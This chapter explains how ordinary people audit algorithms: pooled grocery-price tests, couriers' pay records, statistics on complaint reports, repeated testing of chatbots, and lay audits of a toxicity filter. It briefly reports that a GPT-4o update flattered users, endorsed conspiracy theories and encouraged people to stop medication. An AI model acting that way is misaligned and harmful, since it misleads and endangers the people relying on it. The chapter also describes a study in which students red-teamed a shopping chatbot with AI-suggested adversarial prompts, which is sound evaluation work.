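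## Pooling many people's results and complaints

Anyone can test a video app with an invented account, but testing a courier's pay requires real work, and a made-up mortgage application may be fraud. In such cases, real people have to compare their results to find out how the system treats them. One person can't tell from a single result whether it is part of a pattern. A courier whose pay drops can't tell whether the company changed its formula or customers ordered less that week, and a rejected borrower doesn't know whom the bank accepted.

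People can pool their results in three ways. In a coordinated test, volunteers all do the same thing at the same time. In data donation, they hand over records of what has already happened to them. With open reporting, anyone who believes a system has harmed them can send a complaint at any time, and somebody looks for patterns in the complaints.

### Hundreds of shoppers with one shopping list

Instacart is an American service that delivers groceries from other companies' shops. In 2022 it bought Eversight, whose software helps retailers experiment with prices. Instacart told retailers on its website that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment".

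Three American organisations set out to detect these experiments: the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the product tester Consumer Reports and the newsroom More Perfect Union. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests they ran in September 2025 at three Safeway and two Target stores. Volunteers joined a video call for four of the tests and met in a conference room in Washington, D.C. for the fifth. In each test, everyone selected the same store and put the same 18 to 20 items in their cart at the same time, since a shop may change its prices during the day. At Safeway they chose to collect the order so that delivery costs couldn't affect the result. They took screenshots of the prices and left without buying anything.

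Although 437 people took part, the researchers could use only 193 of the submissions. Some volunteers didn't want to open an Instacart account, and others missed a screenshot or picked the wrong product. Picking an 18-ounce box of Cheerios instead of the 8.9-ounce one would look like a price difference, so the researchers checked the store and the products in each set of screenshots.

About 74% of the items had more than one price. A dozen eggs at a Washington Safeway cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%.

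At the Target in North Canton, Ohio, 24% of the volunteers saw a box of pasta for $1.19, 13% saw it for $1.43 and the rest saw it for $1.39. A shopper who compared prices with one friend would have found no difference almost half the time. The chance of ten shoppers all seeing the same price was about 1%.

The price of a whole basket varied by about 7% on average. Groundwork Collaborative applied this to the $17,424 that Instacart says a household of four spends on groceries in a year, and estimated a possible difference of about $1,200. Instacart called this figure "completely wrong", objecting that the researchers had used an atypical basket and extrapolated from short tests to a whole year.

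The $1,200 is a poor estimate of what a typical family lost. The 7% appears to be the gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets, so a family would lose $1,200 only if it always got the highest total instead of the lowest. In North Canton, the most expensive basket cost 7% more than the cheapest, but only 13% of shoppers saw it, and the average shopper's total was about 2% above the lowest. In Seattle, where 92% of shoppers saw more than the lowest total, the average loss was larger.

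The researchers also checked whether prices depended on who was shopping. They compared volunteers by age, race, gender and income, and in the Target tests by how often they had used Instacart. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. The tests would probably have detected a large surcharge for one of the bigger groups, but they could have missed a small one, or one based on information the researchers hadn't collected.

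Instacart says it assigned customers to prices at random and that neither it nor the retailers used personal data to set the prices. The results fit this explanation. Gardner and Gedye (2026) presented slides titled *Same Cart Different Price* to a UN working group on behalf of the testers. They point out that the company's patents describe grouping customers by age, income and purchase history. Instacart replied that patents use broad language to keep options open. The patents are evidence of what the company could do, but they don't establish that it did so here.

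On 22 December 2025, 13 days after the findings came out, Instacart announced that it was ending all tests of item prices, so two families shopping at the same store at the same time would see the same prices. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, retailers and brands can still test different discounts on different customers. The volunteers had seen something similar in Seattle, where a box of crackers cost everyone $3.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69.

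The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, issued a proposed policy on personalised pricing in August 2026, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Letter to FTC Ferguson 9.9.2026* (2026). *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) reports that in October the FTC ordered Instacart and eight other companies to explain within 45 days how they set prices and, in some cases, gig workers' pay. The FTC can demand the inputs to a price, which volunteers can't see from outside.

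A smaller group could run a simpler version in an evening. In November 2025, 88 volunteers checked only two products at 15 retailers and found signs of similar experiments at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts Farmers Market.

### Couriers who pooled their pay records

Shipt, a delivery company, used to pay its couriers 7.5% of the order plus $5. In 2020 it introduced a new formula without publishing it. Couriers who suspected a pay cut could text a chatbot that Dan Calacci, a doctoral student at MIT, had built with worker groups. According to the tool's sign-up page, *Shopper Transparency Calculator 2.0*, they gave the area where they mostly worked and sent a screenshot of their job history. Software read the figures, and the researchers compared the new pay with what the old formula would have paid.

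Calacci and Pentland (2022), in *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, analysed the records of 140 Shipt workers. Average pay per order had gone up, but 41% of the workers had taken an unannounced pay cut. Noor reports in *Shipt's 'Effort-Based' Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows* that those workers earned 11% less per trip than before.

Average pay can hold steady while many people lose money. Suppose 100 couriers each earn $12 an order. If 41 of them lose 11%, or $1.32, and the other 59 gain $1, the average rises by about five cents. Shipt had said average base pay remained consistent, and the data were compatible with that. But no one could have learned from the company's average or a single courier's payslip that so many people were losing money.

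More couriers seemed to be losing pay over time. In the week before 7 October 2020, 60% of the couriers earned less than they would have under the old formula, according to *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*, a summary on the website of the labour group Coworker.org. Some couriers in Birmingham, Alabama, went on strike the following week.

The 140 workers were volunteers from a workforce of about 200,000, and couriers who had lost money had more reason to take part. The share of all Shipt couriers who lost money could therefore be well below 41%. As Gizmodo pointed out, the screenshots also contained little information about the workers, so the researchers couldn't tell who was losing money or why.

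Later projects collected more data from each worker. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) built a tool with a union of ride-hailing drivers in Colorado, which they describe in *FairFare*. A transparency bill that the union supported had failed in 2023, and some organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data.

Drivers first wanted to investigate misleading bonus offers. But the offers disappear after 15 to 30 seconds and often arrive while they are driving, so collecting screenshots would have been dangerous. They chose instead to study the "take rate", the share of a passenger's fare that the platform keeps. If a passenger pays $30 and the driver receives $18, the take rate is 40%.

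FairFare collected data on more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers over 18 months. Organisers said the data influenced the wording of Colorado's Senate Bill 24-75, a transparency law, and helped it pass. That is their own assessment, but they were in the negotiations. The data are good evidence about these 45 drivers, who contributed almost 1,700 trips each on average, but much weaker evidence about other drivers. Similarly, hundreds of videos from one TikTok account are weak evidence about what other accounts are shown.

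European workers can also pool the copies of their personal data that companies must provide under the GDPR. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) describes a two-year audit of Uber's pay and pricing that researchers carried out with drivers this way. The audit found several harmful trends, and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps platform workers request their data, uses the results in its campaigns. But the method depends on the company's cooperation. Calacci and colleagues note that platforms often failed to comply with Worker Info Exchange's requests, and Calacci and Pentland warn that even a complete response contains only what the company chose to record.

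### Reporting videos that people regretted

In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, had volunteers use a browser extension called RegretsReporter to report YouTube videos they regretted seeing. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) recounts that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who didn't speak English were worst affected.

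Many users were already suspicious of the recommendations, but no single viewer could have discovered the language gap. YouTube responded publicly but didn't say whether it had changed its algorithm, so it's hard to know whether the project changed what people saw.

### What a group's share of complaints can show

Suppose a website collects complaints about a bank's mortgage software, and many come from one ethnic group. The bank may be treating the group badly, or the group may have more applicants or be more likely to complain. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) developed a test that accounts for these possibilities by checking whether a group's share of the reports is more than β (beta) times its share of the users.

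Say the bank has 10,000 applicants, of whom 2,000 belong to the group, and the website receives 1,000 reports, of which 350 come from the group. The group makes up 20% of applicants and 35% of reports:

β = 35% / 20% = 1.75

The group files 17.5 reports per 100 applicants, while applicants as a whole file 10. This gap can have two causes. The bank may harm the group's members more often, or they may file more reports for each case of harm, including reports by people whom the bank treated correctly. The two effects multiply:

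over-representation = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is how often the bank harms members of the group, divided by how often it harms the average applicant. Nobody can read relative reporting off the complaints, but people may be able to agree on an upper limit, *b*. If the group files at most 1.25 times as many reports per case of harm as applicants in general, then:

relative risk ≥ β / *b* = 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4

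Members of the group would suffer harm at least 40% more often than the average applicant. The gap between them and other applicants is larger, because the average includes the group. If the group's risk is 1.4 times the average and everyone else's is 0.9 times the average, the group suffers harm about 56% more often than everyone else.

The result is only as reliable as the assumed limit on reporting. If the group might file 1.75 times as many reports per case of harm, the minimum relative risk falls to 1, and a greater readiness to complain could explain the whole pattern. A careful organiser would therefore publish the result for several values of *b* and let readers judge which is realistic.

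### Testing while the reports come in

Complaints arrive one at a time, and the organiser will want to check the figures regularly. With an ordinary statistical test, frequent checking makes false alarms more likely. Someone tossing a fair coin, for example, can keep going until heads happen to be well ahead, then stop and call the coin biased. A sequential test requires stronger evidence, so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a fixed limit, however often anyone checks. Dai and colleagues set the limit at 10%.

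One of their tests works like a gambler who starts with a separate $1 stake for each group. The gambler uses each stake to bet that the next report will come from that group, at odds that would be fair if the group's share of reports were β times its share of users. If the group's true share of reports is no higher than that, the gambler can't expect to make money. With 29 groups, the test raises an alarm when any stake reaches $290. The chance of a given stake growing that much by luck is at most 1 in 290, so the chance of a false alarm about any of the 29 groups is at most 10%.

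The researchers tried the method on reports to VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine side effects. COVID-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in young men. The researchers replayed the myocarditis reports from 2021 in their original order and looked for any age and sex group whose share of reports was more than double its share of vaccinations. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Two other versions of the test flagged the young men after 34 and 69 reports.

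The test might have identified young men sooner and from less data than the studies that eventually did. But the researchers knew in advance which side effect to examine. In 2021, someone would first have had to suspect myocarditis, as some doctors did after seeing individual patients.

For a harder test, the researchers used 2019 mortgage data from three large American lenders and divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as harm when the applicant's debts were low relative to their income. Since no complaints database existed, they simulated who would report a refusal. The table shows how many reports the betting test needed on average before its first alarm, and the true relative risk of the group it flagged.

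| Who reports | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | Relative risk | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone the lenders refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mainly people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The groups that the test flagged did face a higher risk on average, even when most complaints came from people whom a lender had an obvious reason to refuse. But raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by 11 to 26. Dai and colleagues advise starting with a low β and raising it later, which their method allows. A small website might never collect enough complaints to detect anything but a large disparity.

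The simulation also assumed that two rejected people with similar finances were equally likely to report, whatever their race, age or sex. This is a serious weakness, because in real life a community organisation might urge its members to use the website, or immigrants might be afraid to. Lenders would then seem harsher than they are towards groups that report more often, and more lenient than they are towards groups that report less often.

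### A permanent reporting system for AI products

Dai and colleagues proposed in 2026 that such reporting, which they call "aggregated individual reporting", should become a routine way to evaluate AI systems after release. People report their experiences with one particular system, somebody combines the reports continuously, and certain results lead to action the organiser has planned. For example, a hospital could collect doctors' reports about an AI tool that writes up appointments. If the reports showed that the tool often got medication schedules wrong, the hospital could warn its staff and press the supplier to fix the problem.

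The requirement to combine reports about a single system rules out most existing schemes. Public AI incident databases mainly collect news stories about many systems, which can't show how often any one of them fails. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, and the bank must reply. This may help the customer, but the process isn't designed to look for patterns. Researchers have still found some by analysing the complaints together. VAERS is closer to what Dai and colleagues want, because its staff watch for side effects that people report unusually often.

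They argue that developers already depend on users to find problems, but in a haphazard way. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users complained on social media that it had started to flatter them. It endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week.

The complaints spread partly because the failure affected nearly everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots. A chatbot that gave bad advice only to people with a rare illness would attract far less attention. Researchers can search Reddit posts about ChatGPT for less obvious trends, but those posts aren't written for evaluation and leave out much of what an evaluator would need to know.

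It is hard to decide who should run such a system. A developer knows when it changed its model and can undo the change, but it can also ignore embarrassing results or keep them secret. An outside group can publish its findings or help people sue, but it lacks inside information and needs money for as long as the product is in use. UberCheats, a browser extension that helped couriers check their pay, no longer exists. Dai and colleagues don't know of any widely used public system for AI that fully meets their definition.

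### How pooled evidence goes wrong

Self-selection affects the three methods differently. Instacart's shoppers signed up before they knew what prices they would see, so people shown high prices were no more likely to join. Shipt's couriers had already seen their pay when they decided whether to take part. In an open reporting system, almost everyone who takes part believes something went wrong. A group that can choose its method should therefore recruit people before they know their results, and also ask people with no complaints to take part.

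An organiser may also not know who uses the system. American lenders have to publish data on mortgage applicants, but employers don't publish the ethnic mix of the applicants their software screens. Suppose the group in the bank example makes up 28% of applicants instead of 20%. Its 35% share of the reports is then only 1.25 times its share of applicants. With *b* = 1.25, the minimum relative risk is 1, so the same reports are no longer evidence of discrimination.

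Campaigners can distort an open system with false reports, just as they flood a film or restaurant with bad reviews. If a group makes up 20% of applicants and files 200 of 1,000 honest reports, about 230 false reports in its name would raise its share to 35%. A company's supporters could also hide a real problem. If the group files 350 of 1,000 honest reports, 750 false ones from invented outsiders would lower its share to 20%, matching its share of applicants. The organiser could ask for an application number or check a random sample of reports, but every extra requirement will put off some honest people.

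Donors also risk being identified by the company. Even with the name removed from a courier's pay record, the company may still be able to identify the courier by matching the times, places and amounts to its own data. Organisers can reduce this risk by collecting only the figures they need, deleting screenshots once software has read them and publishing results only for large groups of workers.

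This caution can keep people from finding discrimination against a group, because they need to know who belongs to it. Dai and colleagues could compare side effects by sex and age in VAERS reports, but they couldn't check whether a side effect was more common among Black patients because the reports don't include race or ethnicity.

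## Testing a chatbot or image generator yourself

Someone who suspects that a chatbot gives bad advice, or that an image generator relies on stereotypes, can test it in an afternoon without waiting for others to complain. As with a simulator, the basic method is to change one detail and compare the results. But a chatbot's wording is partly random, so it may answer a question correctly once and get it wrong a minute later. Testers therefore have to ask the same question many times.

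### The procedure

Suppose an electrician suspects that a chatbot advises women to charge less than men. She could test this in six steps:

1. Write down the suspected failure as a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "This chatbot suggests a lower hourly rate to women than to men." A claim like "This chatbot is sexist" is too vague to test.
2. Write two prompts that differ in one respect. Here, a self-employed electrician in Leeds with five years' experience could ask what to charge, as a woman in one prompt and as a man in the other. It helps to add a third prompt with a change that shouldn't matter, such as "Hello" at the start. If the greeting changes the answer as much as the gender does, the gender may not be the reason for the difference.
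3. Ask each prompt many times, in a new conversation each time, with the chatbot's memory and any personal instructions turned off. Otherwise earlier messages can influence the answer. Alternate between the prompts, so that an update halfway through the test affects them equally.
4. Save every answer in full, along with the exact prompt, the date, the model's name and version, and settings such as web search.
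5. Judge the answers by a rule fixed in advance. The electrician could count how many answers suggest less than £40 an hour. If the rule requires judgement, such as whether the advice is discouraging, someone who can't see which prompt produced an answer should apply it.
6. Ask another person to repeat the test from their own account on a different day.

The answer that first made the electrician suspicious shouldn't count towards the result. She noticed it because it was bad, so including it would make failures look more common than they are.

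The date of a test matters because an app may show only a general name for its model. The company can also change the model or its system prompt (the standing instructions that users normally can't see) without telling anyone.

Some image generators let users choose a "seed", the number that sets the random starting point for a picture. The same prompt with the same seed usually produces the same picture, so a tester who repeats a prompt needs to change the seed each time.

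### How many tries are enough

A tester who gets 30 good answers in a row still can't confidently rule out a failure rate of nearly 10%. A chatbot that fails 10% of the time would pass about one in 24 such 30-question tests without a bad answer.

If a chatbot fails with probability *p* on each try, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a system fails 2% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of tries.

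| Tries | Chance of seeing a 2% failure at least once | Failure rate that is still plausible after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | up to 26% |
| 30 | 45% | up to 10% |
| 100 | 87% | up to 3% |
| 300 | 99.8% | up to 1% |

The last column gives an upper limit on the true failure rate, based on a common statistical standard. If the true rate were any higher, a test would find no failures less than 5% of the time. With about 30 or more tries, testers can estimate this limit by dividing three by the number of tries.

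Comparing two prompts also takes more tries than people might expect. Suppose the chatbot suggests less than £40 in nine of 30 answers to the woman and three of 30 answers to the man. The woman gets low answers three times as often, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 10% of the time. If the electrician ran each prompt 100 times and got 30 low answers for the woman and ten for the man, chance would produce a gap at least that large less than once in a thousand tests.

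Repeating one prompt only shows how the chatbot handles that wording. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google, also tests close variants. Its 544 questions, which most people can answer easily, are arranged in groups of four related questions. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when the researchers required them to be right consistently across related questions.

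Much of that drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will get four questions in a row right about 89% of the time. If it had instead failed every question in 3% of the groups and none in the others, its score would have stayed at 97%. The five best models also got at least one question right in every group, so they could do each kind of task but sometimes failed. A tester who asked only once would usually miss such a failure.

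The exam doesn't measure how often chatbots make mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers looked for questions that are hard for models. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. To choose the kinds of question, they started with widely shared posts on X and Reddit in which users showed models making elementary mistakes.

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam. Someone who wants to find an error quickly should probably start by asking a chatbot about pictures.

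### Finding something to test

The electrician already had a suspicion, but many people don't know where to begin. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website built to help people test Stable Diffusion 2.0, a model that makes pictures from text. The site shows the pictures for two prompts side by side. Users can also review their earlier prompts, browse 50 examples based on expert audits and see which kinds of harm other people have reported.

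In one study, 45 university students each spent 40 minutes testing an image generator with a side-by-side view of its pictures. They filed 164 reports, 74% of which compared pictures from different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with the pictures for "Indian people", which were much better in quality. Every student had the side-by-side view, so the study can't show how many of these problems they would have found without it.

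A single pair of picture sets can also mislead. Suppose a generator shows a woman in one in five of its pictures of professors. A set of six pictures, the size one participant mentioned, would then include no women about a quarter of the time. Someone who compared one set of professors with one set of teaching assistants, as a student in the study did, might find a difference that disappeared in the next set. WeAudit's report form has fields for what the tester saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a better result would look like. Another field for how many times the tester repeated the test would make the form more useful.

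The examples helped students get started, but also steered them toward similar topics. After seeing an example that compared "professional" and "unprofessional" hairstyles, one student reported on "professional" and "unprofessional" headshots. Race and gender made up 69% of the tags that students used to name an affected group. Some students explored other topics after seeing what others had covered. One looked for harms to disabled people because the website marked that subject as underexplored.

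Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, tried using AI to suggest the tests. They asked 71 students, most with no red-teaming experience, to look for failures in a shopping chatbot. The students spent 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with a system called HAAC, which has three AI assistants. About half used HAAC first.

One assistant suggested prompts, such as a message from a customer asking which supplements their mother could take instead of medication she can't afford. Another pointed out possible failures in the chatbot's replies, and the third drafted a report, but students could ignore all three assistants.

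With HAAC, an average of 14.2% of each student's prompts produced what the student judged to be a failure, compared with 4.0% without it. Thirty students did better with the assistants, six did worse, and the other 35 found no failures with or without them.

The suggestions also led individual students to try more approaches, 3.3 on average instead of 2.5. Even without help, the 71 students together had tried every approach on the researchers' list, though only two had directly asked the chatbot for private information. A large group may therefore think of most approaches without AI but test some too rarely to find much.

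Some students found that the suggestions limited them. One began writing prompts in the AI's style, and another wondered whether seeing examples early had narrowed their thinking. A group could avoid this by having everyone write down their own ideas before turning the AI on.

### Judging the answers

Some of HAAC's improvement may have come from how students judged the replies rather than from better prompts. One of the assistants flagged a possible failure in 275 of 310 replies, or 89%. Students counted only 51 of the 310 prompts as successes, so they didn't accept every flag as a real failure. But when the assistant flagged a reply, they recorded the same type of failure as it did 96% of the time. They also submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without edits.

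The students rated 43% of the exchanges as high or critical severity when they had AI help, compared with 14% when they worked alone. Even the prompts they wrote themselves succeeded more often with HAAC (12.9% compared with 4.4%). They may have learned from the AI's suggestions, or its flags may have made them quicker to call something a failure. To separate these explanations, experts would have to judge all the replies without knowing which came from sessions with AI. People who use an AI to look for failures can limit its influence on their judgment by writing down their own verdict before reading the AI's.

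People can also be satisfied with a chatbot that hasn't done what they wanted. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension for reporting ChatGPT conversations. Users submit a link to the conversation, describe what they wanted and how it went, and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

Over two weeks, 26 students submitted 206 reports, and the researchers analysed 194 of them. The average rating was 4.19 out of 5, but in 45 conversations (about 23%), the student's rating or comments showed that they hadn't achieved their goal. One student rated a conversation 4 after 16 follow-up exchanges, but noted that the answers were inaccurate about 10% of the time.

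The 23% doesn't measure how often ChatGPT fails, because the researchers asked for conversations worth reflecting on and students chose which ones to submit. If students were more likely to report problems, the true rate would be lower. But they also couldn't report mistakes they hadn't noticed, which would make the true rate higher.

Conversations with follow-up questions failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those with a single question. This doesn't show that follow-up questions cause failures, since people who get a good answer straight away have less reason to continue. But testers who only ask single questions may miss common problems. In ten of the 45 failed conversations, ChatGPT didn't produce a usable result no matter how often the student rephrased the request. To test for this, someone could write the follow-up messages in advance and send the same ones in every conversation.

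It helps to have other people check a report, but most of them may miss a harm that others recognize. Deng and colleagues recruited 84 people online to check the students' reports about Stable Diffusion. On average, 80% of those who checked a report understood why the student thought the pictures were harmful. The most common reason for disagreement was unclear writing. In a few cases, most of the checkers couldn't see a harm that everyone on the research team understood. The researchers suspect that few of the checkers belonged to the communities of the students who wrote these reports.

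Some mistakes are hard to recognise without local knowledge. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops with 22 educators at two public elementary schools in Hawai'i, where schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. Half of the participants had encountered bias when using AI for work. One had asked ChatGPT to organise traditional stories for the school year and found that it had mixed up two stories about Maui, a figure in Hawaiian tradition. Others pointed out unnatural Hawaiian phrases or missing marks for a consonant that English spelling leaves out.

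The researchers also showed participants a maths puzzle about children picking pineapples, which an AI had written for fifth graders in Honolulu. The teachers considered the pineapples shallow, and potentially offensive, because pineapple plantations were part of Hawai'i's colonisation, though someone on the mainland might think them a friendly local touch. The teachers would have preferred a food from their students' own lives, such as taro.

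The teachers then designed tools they would like to have. They wanted to see which sources an answer relied on, whether it presented a Western or a Native Hawaiian perspective, and which parts might be a problem. They also wanted to trace how the knowledge in a source had been passed down, which is important in Hawaiian culture, so a list of links wouldn't be enough.

These were sketches from one-hour workshops, so the study can't show whether such tools would help teachers catch more mistakes. Each workshop also opened with a presentation covering AI bias, which may have influenced the concerns participants raised.

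Teachers can use their knowledge to test a chatbot without a new tool. Before asking it to retell a story about Maui, they could list the events that belong in the story and decide that adding an event from another story counts as a failure. A colleague who knows the stories could then check 30 of the chatbot's versions against the list.

### Keeping a record that others can use

Park and colleagues showed the students' reports about the shopping chatbot to four people who evaluate AI for online retail. The evaluators wanted to know how much the students had tested, as well as what had gone wrong. Ten failures in 20 prompts about medicines would be much more worrying than ten in 1,000, so testers should save the acceptable answers too.

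The evaluators also differed in what they would look at first. One began with the most common type of failure and another with the most severe. A third would report privacy and fairness problems however rare they were. A report that gives both the number and severity of failures would suit all three.

One evaluator wanted to replay, under the same conditions, a series of prompts that had exposed a problem, to see whether a fix had worked. Such a test also needs enough repeats. Suppose a chatbot gave dangerous advice in 10% of tries, and the company says it has solved the problem. Even if the fix did nothing, someone who repeats the prompt ten times would see no dangerous advice about 35% of the time. With 30 repeats, that falls to about 4%.

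If an AI helped with the testing, the record should include its version and what it contributed. Otherwise a chatbot may appear to have improved only because the testing AI has become less strict. The evaluators also asked how recently HAAC's suggestions had been updated, and one worried that AI-written prompts would become too similar.

Testers should save the text of each conversation instead of relying on a link. Ojewale and colleagues had to leave out 12 of their 206 reports because the links to the conversations no longer worked. A saved copy also lets a tester remove names and other private details before sharing it.

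### Public sites for comparing and testing models

Some websites let people compare models without opening an account with each company. On compar:IA, which the French culture ministry launched in 2024, visitors ask a question and read answers from two unnamed models. They can vote for the answer they prefer before finding out which models wrote them. The electrician tested one chatbot by changing the question. Putting the same question to two models could help her find out whether a bad answer is peculiar to one chatbot.

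The votes are less useful for measuring how often models fail. They come from volunteers who ask about whatever interests them, mainly in French. Voters may favour a longer or more confident answer without checking whether it is correct. Even a fair vote only shows which of two answers someone preferred, and both could be wrong. A model may also behave differently on such a site than in its company's own app, where it can have different instructions and tools.

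The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in AI, launched Weval in 2025 for people who want to write tests that others can reuse. An author writes a set of prompts and lists what a good answer should include or avoid. The site sends the prompts to several models and publishes their scores. A tenants' group could use it to check whether chatbots give the correct notice period for an eviction, and repeat the test when new models come out.

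Weval's results depend on who writes the tests, so subjects that matter to people who have never heard of the site may be missing. Weval uses language models to score answers against the author's list. An AI judge may have the same blind spots as the models it scores, so authors should check some scores by hand.

Google is also asking the public for test questions through a contest on Kaggle, its website for data science competitions. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the three-week contest, announced with the exam on 24 November, offers $50,000 in prizes to people who find tasks that frontier models still fail. Because the contest rewards people for finding failures, the winning entries will show what kinds of mistakes the models make, but not how common those mistakes are.

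## Whether lay testers find failures that experts miss

Advocates of public testing often say that ordinary users catch failures experts miss. This claim can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Lay testers find real failures | Somebody else checks the reports and confirms them |
| Lay testers find failures that experts had not reported | A search of earlier expert work on the same system finds nothing about them |
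| Lay testers find failures that experts would not have found with equal effort | Experts test the same system for as long, with the same tools, and miss them |

The claim about equal effort is the hardest to establish, because any two groups of testers will find somewhat different faults. Suppose 20 experts test a chatbot for two hours and find 30 faults, and 20 residents do the same and find 24, ten of which the experts missed. A second group of 20 experts might have found 12 faults that the first group missed, in which case recruiting more experts would have helped more than recruiting residents. A fair study would need the residents and both expert groups, and judges who confirm the faults without knowing who reported them.

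The best-known studies of lay testing didn't include an expert group working under the same conditions, so they can't show that experts would have missed the failures lay testers found. They can show that those failures are real and, sometimes, that nobody had reported them before.

### An audit of a comment filter

Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores how "toxic" a comment is from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Publishers such as *The New York Times* have used the service to flag comments for moderators. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

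Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, built a website called IndieLabel that lets people without technical training audit Perspective. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an article from the university's AI institute, describes the procedure:

1. The tester rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Some are clear cases and others are close to the line.
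2. IndieLabel predicts how the tester would rate thousands of other comments. To do this, it uses the ratings of the people who labelled Perspective's training data, much as a film site recommends films by finding viewers with similar tastes. This takes about 30 seconds.
3. The tester chooses a topic, or types in some words, and sees a chart of where Perspective's scores differ from the predicted ratings.
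4. The tester reads the comments behind the chart, picks examples and explains in a report what Perspective got wrong.

A tester can cover several topics in half an hour. Without the predictions, they would have to rate thousands of comments by hand before they could say much about the system as a whole. But a prediction can be wrong, so a gap on the chart may be IndieLabel's mistake rather than Perspective's. Testers also judge Perspective by their own opinions, which can conflict. Some participants objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when it was used as an insult, while others thought nobody should use it at all, so no filter could satisfy both groups.

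Seventeen people without technical training tried the tool. They found problems that formal audits had already identified, which is good evidence that lay testers can find real faults. They also raised two problems that Lam and colleagues call "previously underreported". Perspective let through veiled hate, and it flagged slurs that marginalised groups had reclaimed. Stanford HAI's article makes the stronger claim that nobody had flagged such problems before.

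That is wrong about the reclaimed slurs. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, had tested Perspective and three other models on 3,728 short sentences, each designed to check one specific ability. Perspective's results included these:

| Type of sentence | Sentences | Perspective was right |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful: calls a group scum or pests | 140 | 98.6% |
| Hateful: insults a group indirectly | 140 | 85.0% |
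| Harmless: uses a reclaimed slur | 81 | 28.4% |
| Harmless: quotes hate speech to criticise it | 173 | 15.6% |

Perspective wrongly flagged more than two-thirds of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, and experts had published this two years before the IndieLabel study.

The finding about veiled hate is more likely to be new. HateCheck gave little sign of a serious problem, since Perspective caught 85% of its indirect insults. But the test sentences averaged only about nine words, and researchers had written them for the purpose, so they may have been easier than real comments. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 audit that found Perspective systematically missed implicit hate. The 17 participants may have noticed this problem before it appeared in published research.

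HateCheck also shows that expert tests can depend on what non-experts know. To decide what to test, Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Most had no technical background, and most had been targets of online hate. Several complained that filters penalise people who quote a hateful comment to criticise it. The researchers added such sentences, and Perspective got most of them wrong.

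Nobody gave IndieLabel to a group of experts for the same half hour. Earlier expert audits are a useful comparison, but they used other methods and took different amounts of time. Some of the participants' results may be due to the tool, which might have helped experts just as much.

Few people will be able to repeat the audit, because Jigsaw plans to shut Perspective down on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Checking an old report was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users keep using an earlier version. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. They report that when researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. After the shutdown, people will still be able to search the published scores for patterns,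 but they won't be able to test their own sentences.

### Contests to make a system fail

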